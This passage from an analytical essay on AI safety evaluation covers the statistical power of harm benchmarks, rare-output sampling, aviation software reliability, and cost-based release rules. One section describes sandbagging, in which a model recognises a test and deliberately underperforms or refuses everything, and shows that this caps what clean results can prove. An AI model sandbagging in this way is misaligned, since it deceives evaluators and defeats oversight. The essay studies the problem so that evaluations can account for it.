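Kaur applies these calculations to eight public test suites to estimate each one's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another. When the higher rate is 1 per cent, power ranges from 15 per cent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59 per cent for a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. AdvBench has 23 per cent. None reaches the usual target of 80 per cent, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8 per cent, half of the suites have enough power.

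The suites are better at putting an upper bound on a single model's harm rate, which is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5 per cent if its true harm rate is 1 per cent. None has the 2,995 needed if the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

Kaur's audit compares the suites only by number of prompts, because Kaur applied the same assumed harm rates to all of them. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, not whether it produces harmful outputs, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur discloses all of this and says that the figures don't rank the suites by quality.

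Kaur's more important result concerns harms too rare for any feasible test to find. If a developer can run at most N independent prompts and wants a likelihood ratio of τ or lower, a clean result can achieve that only when the dangerous rate is above roughly −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. Kaur sets N at 100,000 and r at one-half. With those values, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only if the dangerous rate is above about one harmful output in 72,000, and can cut the odds a hundredfold only if it is above about one in 11,000. For rarer harms, Kaur says developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

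Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, and nobody has measured those rates well. The limit also depends on the budget, so it isn't fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had each of five fairly small open models answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each, which gave more than three million answers per model. Generating 100,000 outputs is therefore clearly possible. But Kaur's N counts requests that are really different from one another, and writing 100,000 of those is much harder.

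### Rare outputs from a single request

Angell and colleagues' results show why one clean answer per request is weak evidence of safety. They gave five models the same 313 requests without any special attack. For each request, they took the model's single most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

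Those figures depend on the automated judge that decided which answers were harmful. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63 per cent of requests. The rise is probably real, because the five models differ widely under the same judge, but its size is less certain than the reported decimal places imply.

Even 10,000 samples can miss rare unsafe outputs. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rare unsafe outputs from a well-trained model may be, and ten answers per prompt as an example of a reasonable testing budget. Even at a rate of one in a million, a popular product that receives a million such requests a day would produce one unsafe output a day on average.

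Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more readily, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered version. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and each estimate applies to only one request.

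Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a minimum rate, by searching for harmful answers to a given request and adding up their probabilities. They can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the exact chance of a particular answer. The true rate must be at least the total, even if the search missed some harmful answers, as long as the answers found were correctly judged harmful. This method can confirm a harm that ordinary sampling would miss, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out harm, because the minimum is then zero.

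### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Software engineers faced the same problem more than thirty years ago. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

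In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. One copy would have to run for about 1.1 million years before engineers could expect a failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would have to run for 114 years.

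Engineers hoped to get round this by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each program errs once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two will err together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence at such low rates without the testing that combining programs was supposed to avoid.

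A developer can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if they fail independently. Suppose Heron wrongly complies with one dangerous request in a thousand, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. If those failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one dangerous request in a million. But a request in an obscure language might defeat both, and the true figure could then be close to one in a thousand. The developer would need to test the two safeguards together, which means looking for a rare event.

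Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nobody had any prior knowledge of its reliability, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only one-half. The same calculation works for prompts. If every harm rate is assumed to be equally likely before testing, then after 520 clean answers Heron has about an even chance of refusing all of the next 520 requests.

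Prior knowledge can support a stronger conclusion than the test alone, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who need a typical time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand. A clean test will satisfy them only if they already believed the software met that requirement. Littlewood and Strigini thought such a belief was rarely justified for new software, because engineers had little evidence of how well their methods of building it worked.

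In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that their basic message still holds. They object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the test equipment worked and whether the judge of right and wrong answers was reliable. Automated judges of AI outputs raise the same doubt about reliability.

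Ignoring prior knowledge also has drawbacks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper 95 per cent bound in a decision for the sake of caution can backfire. Suppose Heron has no harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an older model has 20 in 5,000. Their upper bounds are nearly equal, at about 0.57 and 0.58 per cent. But if every rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is about 0.19 per cent for Heron and 0.42 per cent for the older model. A developer choosing between them by their bounds would miss this difference.

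### Prompts that resemble one another

So far, each of Heron's 520 prompts has counted as a separate trial. But people often build test sets from a smaller number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of about 153. By the rule of three, the upper bound is then about 2 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent.

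Kaur cautions that this approximation is rough for a clean result, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, which isn't quite the same as the chance of seeing no harmful outputs. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. With the same family size and correlation, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent. The true loss of information is smaller than the shortcut's estimate, but the bound still doubles. In the worst case, when all the prompts in a family succeed or fail together, Heron's developer has effectively run only about 21 trials and the bound is 13 per cent.

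Sampling several answers to each prompt causes the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95 per cent interval for the rate of such responses runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

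### Tests unlike real use

If most harmful outputs come from a kind of request the testers never tried, the rate of harmful outputs in real use could be anything, no matter how many clean results they have. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had some success predicting average and worst-case harm on new requests from a set of measured ones, but those predictions also depend on the new requests resembling the old.

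Kaur measured the difference between tests and real use by comparing the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. But those messages came mostly from ordinary users, and prompts that test resistance to attack should differ from ordinary requests, so the gap is only limited evidence against the tests. The test prompts should be compared with real attacks instead, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

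### Weak attempts to draw out an ability

Testers can miss a dangerous ability because their methods are poor. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the memory errors known as buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

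Like OpenAI, Barnett and Thiergart treat test results as lower bounds on a model's ability, but they allow one partial exception. If evaluators are reliably better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, the evaluators' failure to do so is some evidence of what attackers could achieve. Evaluators might get that advantage by testing a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, as long as the developer keeps that version from being stolen. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this.

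A developer needs a positive control to find out whether its testers are good enough. Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to get Heron to solve a difficult laboratory problem, and fails. Heron may lack the ability, or the team may have been unable to draw it out. The control is to have the same team test models that are known to have the ability. If the team nearly always succeeds with those models, its failure with Heron is evidence that Heron lacks the ability, but the result means very little if the team fails with them too.

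Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to expert campaigns. Suppose the experts succeed with 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly appear to succeed with 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one-ninth. If a dangerous model fails on 0.1 per cent of fixed prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent, the developer would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence. The difference is so large in this example because a campaign separates dangerous models from acceptable ones much better than any one prompt does.

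A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the experts also appeared to succeed with 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed campaign would have a ratio of only two-thirds, and five failures in a row would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Evaluators often report an attack's success rate alone, but it is a poor guide to what the attack's failure would prove. The number of prompts in a campaign is no guide either, because an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

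Kaur made up these percentages to show how the formula works, and real ones would be hard to get. If a team succeeded with ten positive controls out of ten, the lower 95 per cent bound on its success rate would still be only 74 per cent. With that figure, a failed campaign has a ratio of about 0.29 instead of one-ninth, which is still equivalent to about 2,500 fixed prompts. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure, since it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Finding a control is also somewhat circular, because nobody knows that a model has an ability until someone has drawn it out, so there may be no control for an ability that no model has yet shown.

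### Models that behave differently when tested

A positive control also has to behave like the model under test, and it may not if Heron can tell it is being evaluated. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model with its own aims might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Some researchers propose training such a model on examples of the task until it shows its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this could work for known kinds of attack, but not for skills beyond those of the people who write the examples.

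Extra prompts don't solve this problem. Suppose one dangerous model in ten would recognise the test and refuse everything. A dangerous model would then pass cleanly at least 10 per cent of the time, whether the test had 520 prompts or a million. Since an acceptable model can't pass more than 100 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for a clean result can't be lower than one-tenth. To cut the odds of danger a hundredfold, Heron's developer would first need evidence that at most one dangerous model in a hundred would recognise the test and refuse everything.

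## How the costs of error set the standard of proof

If a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1 per cent and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.5 per cent, a dangerous model would be about 0.07 times as likely as an acceptable one to produce Heron's 520 clean answers. Whether this likelihood ratio is low enough for release depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back an acceptable one.

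### The release rule

Suppose Heron's developer can put a cost on each error, in money, lives or any other unit, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let P be the chance that Heron is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Releasing Heron has an expected cost of P times the cost of a false clearance. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. The developer should release Heron if

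P × (cost of a false clearance) ≤ (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Let L be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left-hand side is the odds that Heron is dangerous. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer may release Heron once those odds are 1 to 100 or lower, a chance of about 1 per cent or less.

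The odds after a test are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kaur therefore sets the evidence threshold by requiring the test to bring the likelihood ratio down to 1/(L × O). With even prior odds, O is 1, so an L of 100 requires a ratio of 0.01, and Heron's ratio of 0.07 is too high.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what a decision implies about costs. A developer that started from even odds and released Heron based on those 520 answers would be acting as if a false clearance were at most 14 times as costly as a false alarm. If the dangerous rate were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same test would justify release only if a false clearance were at most 1.3 times as costly. That ratio would be very hard to defend for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

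### Severity and rarity

The table shows how many clean answers the rule requires if the odds start even and an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. Kaur gives the figures for an L of 100, and the others follow from her formula.

| L | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |
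| 1,000,000 | 2,743 | 27,611 | 276,290 |

Raising L from 100 to 1,000,000 makes a false clearance 10,000 times worse but only triples the number of prompts needed. Making the harm 100 times rarer multiplies that number by about 100. The number of prompts grows with the logarithm of L because each clean answer multiplies the odds of danger by the same fraction. At a 1 per cent rate, about 457 more clean answers cover a tenfold increase in L. A rarer harm makes every answer less informative, so rarity does far more than severity to make a test impractical.

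Severity should also affect which harm rate counts as dangerous, so it matters more than the table suggests. If each harmful output does 100 times as much damage, a rate of 0.01 per cent does as much total damage as a rate of 1 per cent did before. A developer that lowers its threshold for a dangerous rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent needs 92,097 clean answers instead of 915, even if L stays the same.

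A high L also requires more confidence that dangerous models don't recognise the test. If L is 1,000,000 and more than one dangerous model in a million would recognise the test and refuse everything, no number of clean answers would justify release.

A developer also should not require 915 clean answers in a row, because an acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5 per cent would pass only about 1 per cent of the time. In a longer test, 15 harmful outputs in 3,000 prompts, the average for such a model, would be as strong evidence as 915 clean answers.

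A failure by Kaur's hypothetical expert team has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth, so only three failed campaigns would satisfy an L of 100, and seven would satisfy an L of 1,000,000. Each campaign would have to start afresh, with different people and no shared information.

### Inductive risk

The release rule makes the standard of proof depend on a judgement about costs. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't leave such judgements out and follow the evidence alone, as some people would prefer evaluators to do. No amount of evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would rightly want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch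 of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replies that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. This reply is weaker than his main argument, since a scientist can report a range of probabilities without committing to any one of them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they have to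 make value judgements for practical reasons.

Douglas (2000) makes a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by looking at choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. She takes the term "inductive risk", the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Too many false positives would make dioxins look more harmful than they are and lead to excessive regulation, while too many false negatives would leave the public underprotected. Testing more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

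Value judgements also affected the data. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rat livers in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists disagreed about some growths and classified those by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation after their review. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists, which normally guards against bias, would have been less effective here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

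AI evaluators face the same choice when they grade answers. Suppose four of Heron's 520 answers are borderline, with some useful detail but not enough to act on. The upper 95 per cent bound on Heron's harm rate is 0.57 per cent if the evaluators count these answers as harmless and about 1.8 per cent if they count them as harmful. They have to choose one or the other, even if they never consider the consequences of a wrong grade.

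The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought scientists should leave weighing the consequences to whoever uses their findings. Douglas replies that people treat scientists' conclusions as authoritative, and that decision-makers never hear about many of the choices behind them. AI evaluators can partly address this by reporting the result under both ways of grading the borderline answers and leaving L to the people who decide on release, but they can't do this for every choice they make.

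### Error rates in drug trials

Drug regulators also have to balance the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work against the risk of rejecting one that does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 per cent, however serious the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculate what the limit would be if the FDA based it on the costs of both errors.

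They estimate the cost of rejecting an effective drug by scoring the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using US figures on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They base the cost of approving an ineffective drug on the harm from side effects of medical treatment, which they put at 0.07 for every disease. They assume an even chance that the drug works, then find the trial size and error rate that minimise the total expected cost. In the table, L is the cost per patient of a wrong approval divided by that of a wrong rejection.

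| Disease | Severity | L | Best limit on wrong approvals | Patients in each arm of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.1 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, the best limit is about 11 times the usual one, because patients with no other treatment lose far more from missing an effective drug than from taking a useless one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, the journal version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best limit at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) reports that Lo and others also applied the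 method to ten cancer trials.

FEE's opinion piece *A Deadly Caution* (2015) praises the study and argues that the FDA is far too conservative, which reflects only part of the study's findings. The study also finds the usual standard too lenient for diabetes and prostate cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also count the harm from the time that testing takes, which the release rule leaves out. If the drug works, each extra patient in each arm delays it for everyone else, and they assume this delay does 0.004 per cent as much harm as rejecting the drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm is therefore as harmful as a 4 per cent chance of rejecting an effective drug. This is partly why the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

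The same reasoning can show when further evidence is worth gathering. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) tests this on models that predict a property of materials. Acting on benchmark results alone led to wrong decisions on 20.3 per cent of candidate materials. Measuring a material whenever the benchmark left the decision open cut this to about 0.13 per cent, and cost less overall if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. On a set of chemicals where benchmarks were misleading only 1.2 per cent of the time, a measurement had to cost less than about 1.2 per cent as much as a wrong decision to be worthwhile. Heron's developer has a harder choice, because another round of tests may not settle whether the model is dangerous.

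The FDA has since shown interest in setting standards this way. Its nonbinding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says that one approach is to choose the success criteria for a trial that minimise expected loss. AI developers could borrow the method but not the numbers. Health researchers have long records of death and disability, whereas the harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous model is a guess, even in an estimate as detailed as the one Anterola and colleagues made for cyberattacks.

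### Disputed prior odds

The release rule depends on prior odds, and experts disagree widely about how likely a new model is to be dangerous. With an L of 100 and a dangerous rate of 1 per cent, someone who starts with a 10 per cent chance of danger needs 478 clean answers, and someone who starts with 90 per cent needs 1,351. This less than threefold difference is small compared with the effect of rarity. But someone who starts with 1 per cent needs only two clean answers, so a developer that is confident enough that its model is safe can use the rule to justify hardly testing it.

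The drug study's results also depend heavily on its prior, the assumed chance that a drug works. For a pancreatic cancer drug, raising that chance from 50 to 60 per cent would raise the best limit on wrong approvals from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent.

The FDA's draft deals with this by asking companies to specify and justify their prior before the trial. It also says they can check how the design performs under a range of plausible assumptions. The draft describes a prior as information available before the study, which *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers to calling it a subjective belief. The post notes that conventional trials also use prior information, for instance to decide how many patients to enrol.

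For Heron, that information might include results from older models and from early versions of Heron. Experts would still disagree about the prior, but the developer could work out the verdict for each expert's prior. The disagreement doesn't matter if every prior leads to release, but if the verdicts differ, the developer knows that the decision depends on the prior and not on the test.

### Who pays for each error

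L treats all costs as if they fell on one person, but the two errors harm different people. A false alarm costs the developer sales, may help its competitors, and keeps a useful product from customers. A false clearance could harm people who never used the model. FEE argues that this kind of split makes drug regulators too cautious, because newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI developer may have the opposite bias, since delay hurts it directly while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others.

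*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can lead developers to deploy advanced AI too readily. Two developers race for a winner-takes-all prize, and a catastrophe would ruin both. Let π be the chance that deployment is safe, I the investment it requires and D the loss that each developer would suffer in a catastrophe. A developer that fully counts its own loss will deploy if the prize is worth at least [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Deployment is worthwhile for the two together only if the prize is at least [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. With a 90 per cent chance of safety, an investment of 10 and a loss of 100 each, the leading developer would deploy for a prize of about 22, but deployment would be worthwhile for the pair only at about 33 or more. The model includes only the two developers' losses, so counting the harm to everyone else would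 widen the gap.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer set L, and to count everyone's costs in it. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, perhaps joined by doctors, drug company executives and policymakers, estimate the costs of each error. FDA officials would still make the decision. AI has no comparable arrangement, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved the problem of making developers' criteria for acceptable risk more consistent.

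A developer that sets its own loss figure, L, can at least set it before testing. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a company could otherwise choose a figure that favours approval.

### Losses with no agreed value

Some people would refuse to put a finite value on the harm from a catastrophe that killed millions. L is then infinite and 1/L is zero. No test can bring the odds of danger down to zero, so the rule would never permit releasing a model that had any chance of causing such a catastrophe.

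US regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have faced a similar problem. Douglas describes how they assume that no dose of a chemical that damages DNA is completely safe, but accept a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. An AI developer could likewise require that a model have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The developer would not have to state how bad the catastrophe would be, but the limit leads to the same decisions as an L of about 1,000,000, so anyone who accepts it has in effect accepted a finite L.

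### The dispute over precaution

An infinite L resembles the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls this form "literally paralyzing". He argues that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids every option. Releasing Heron might help someone make a weapon, withholding it might slow biologists working on a vaccine, and nobody can prove that either choice is harmless.

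Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle. His earlier article *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, distinguishes it from a weak version that applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and doesn't reverse the burden of proof. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) recommends weighing costs against benefits instead. The release rule does this, and with a finite L it always gives an answer. It can still be very cautious, since an L of 1,000,000 would keep a model off the market even if its chance of being dangerous were only one in 100,000.

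Defenders of precaution say that cost-benefit analysis can also justify early intervention. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that it can do so when harms may spread quickly and grow exponentially, as in a pandemic. By the time regulators have conclusive evidence of such a harm, it may be too late to contain it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, answers the objection with Sunstein's own work. He supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for worst cases whose probability nobody can estimate, and the paper argues that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of danger. It also cites European law. The European Commission has said that precautionary measures cannot be judged by economic cost-benefit analysis alone, and an EU court has put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. This ranking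 helps when delay costs only money, but not with Heron if withholding the model would also lead to deaths by delaying a vaccine.

Under a more modest version of the principle, people need only take relatively undemanding steps to protect any system that has a significant probability of being sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this version in a debate about whether AI systems can suffer. But it objects that people can't apply the principle with confidence if they don't know whether a system's probability of sentience is high enough.

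The release rule also favours precautions that sacrifice little, without needing a separate principle. Suppose making Heron refuse some laboratory questions would prevent the same harm as holding it back, at a hundredth of the loss. If L is 100 for holding the model back, it is 10,000 for adding the refusals. The developer should therefore add them if the odds that Heron is dangerous are above 1 to 10,000, even when the evidence is far too weak to justify withholding the model.

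## Why testing can fail to reach a verdict, and how stopping rules help

The release rule can be applied at any odds of danger, but someone first has to decide that testing is over. A gate makes that decision harder because it can stay shut indefinitely without anyone finding that the model is dangerous. More testing removes only some of the reasons this happens.

### Conditions that no test can meet

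Suppose Heron's developer requires proof that no method can get Heron to produce a working procedure for making a pathogen. One successful attempt would refute the claim, but a failed attempt rules out only the method tried. Other methods always remain, including ones nobody has invented yet, so the claim would still be unproven after a thousand failed campaigns. Under this requirement, the developer can only reject the release or keep postponing it.

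The developer can avoid this problem by replacing the claim with one about a finite piece of work. For example, the new claim might be that six specialists spent two weeks on a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests and failed, while the same team succeeded with nine out of ten positive controls. The specialists can finish that work by a known date, and a reviewer can check that they did. The new claim is much weaker than the original. Nine successes in ten put the lower 95 per cent bound on the team's success rate at only about 61 per cent, so the team might miss a dangerous model nearly two times in five. But the developer can now decide whether that is good enough, given the consequences of error.

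A numerical condition can also be impossible to meet. If a harm is so rare that no practical number of prompts could bound its rate, a model cannot pass a release condition that requires such a bound, however well it behaves. The developer can find this out with a short calculation before testing begins.

### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was stuck in a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models had enough biological knowledge to do well on most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

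A trial can be too small to give a clear result, but a larger one takes longer. In Heron's trial, seven of twenty novices finished with the model's help and four of twenty without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling in the share who finish, from 20 to 40 per cent, the developer would need about 80 people in each group. If the laboratory can take forty people every two months, the trial would last eight months instead of two. If the developer releases a new model every six months, Heron's successor would be out before the trial ended.

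A late finding that Heron helps novices would still be useful, because a more capable successor probably helps them too. But if Heron doesn't help them, the successor still might. Slow studies can therefore indicate that later models have an ability, but they are poor at ruling it out, which a developer needs to do before a release.

Anthropic says the ambiguity also weakened its case to other companies and governments, which it had hoped to persuade to act with evidence that a threshold had been reached. Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it had rewritten its policy, so it had a reason to stress how hard the old one was to apply. The announcement includes no figures from the trial, so readers can't judge from it whether a larger trial would have settled the question.

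### Ten gates at once

A developer may also require several checks to all succeed. Suppose Heron must pass ten checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of being inconclusive. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one is inconclusive is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, even if Heron is harmless and every check is a good one. With twenty checks, that chance rises to about 88 per cent. To keep it to 10 per cent with ten checks, the developer would need each check to be inconclusive only about 1 per cent of the time.

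Real checks aren't fully independent. If the same few models get inconclusive results on every check, the overall figure could be as low as 10 per cent.

Repeating an inconclusive check sometimes helps. If the first run was inconclusive only by chance, and the second also has a 10 per cent chance of being inconclusive, one repeat cuts the overall chance of an inconclusive result from 65 to about 10 per cent. But if the graders lack a document they need, or Heron recognises the test, the second run will probably be inconclusive too.

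### Missing evidence in 30 AI agents

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often missing evidence leaves a gate undecided. It covered 30 public software projects for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. For each project, three language-model judges read an extract of up to 90,000 characters from the code and documentation and rated 40 features from 0 to 3, abstaining if the evidence might be in a file they hadn't seen.

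Two gates applied to every project. The basics gate covered requirements such as documentation that explains what the agent is for and how to run it. The safety gate required a rating of at least 2 for up to six safeguards, such as a limit on how long the agent can run and human approval for actions with serious consequences.

| Gate | Passed | Failed on a rated shortfall | Undetermined because of missing ratings |
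|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety | 1 | 26 | 3 |

The safety gate result came from missing evidence for only 3 of the 30 projects and from adverse findings for 26. At the basics gate, every project that didn't pass was held back only by missing evidence. One more project had too few ratings overall for a definite level, which brought the total without a definite level to 12 of the 30.

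Naik and colleagues examined all 22 cases in which a feature needed for a gate had no rating. In every case, the judges had named material that was in the project but not in their extract. Nineteen cases involved a code or data file, and three involved a part of the introductory document that the extract had cut off. These results therefore reflect a limit of the assessment and are not evidence about the agents' safety. Naik and colleagues plan to record whether evidence is absent from the project or only from the extract.

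Repeating the assessment did little to fill the gaps. When a second panel read the same extracts, 27 of 30 projects got the same level as before. In another comparison, in which the extracts had changed for most projects, only 11 of 22 got the same level. A developer that reruns an inconclusive check on the same evidence may therefore get a stable result that is no more informative than the first.

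The results also depended heavily on how missing ratings were treated. Naik and colleagues give an undecided project the lower end of its possible range. If they had ignored missing ratings at the gates instead, 11 of the 30 projects would have received a higher level. They disclose that they adopted the stricter rule after seeing results under an earlier one.

The study rated code and documents and did not test any model for dangerous abilities. The judges were all models from one family, and the people who designed the method also ran the study. Its percentages therefore can't serve as estimates of how often developers' own gates are inconclusive.

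### A good number without the evidence behind it

Evaluators can also get a result within the safe limit and still lack what they need to accept it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, reports an example from aircraft design. A language model wrote the program that defined the shape of a section of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, and conventional software calculated the stresses in it. The highest stress that counted under Tan's rules was 246.5 megapascals, about 53 per cent of the 469 the metal could take.

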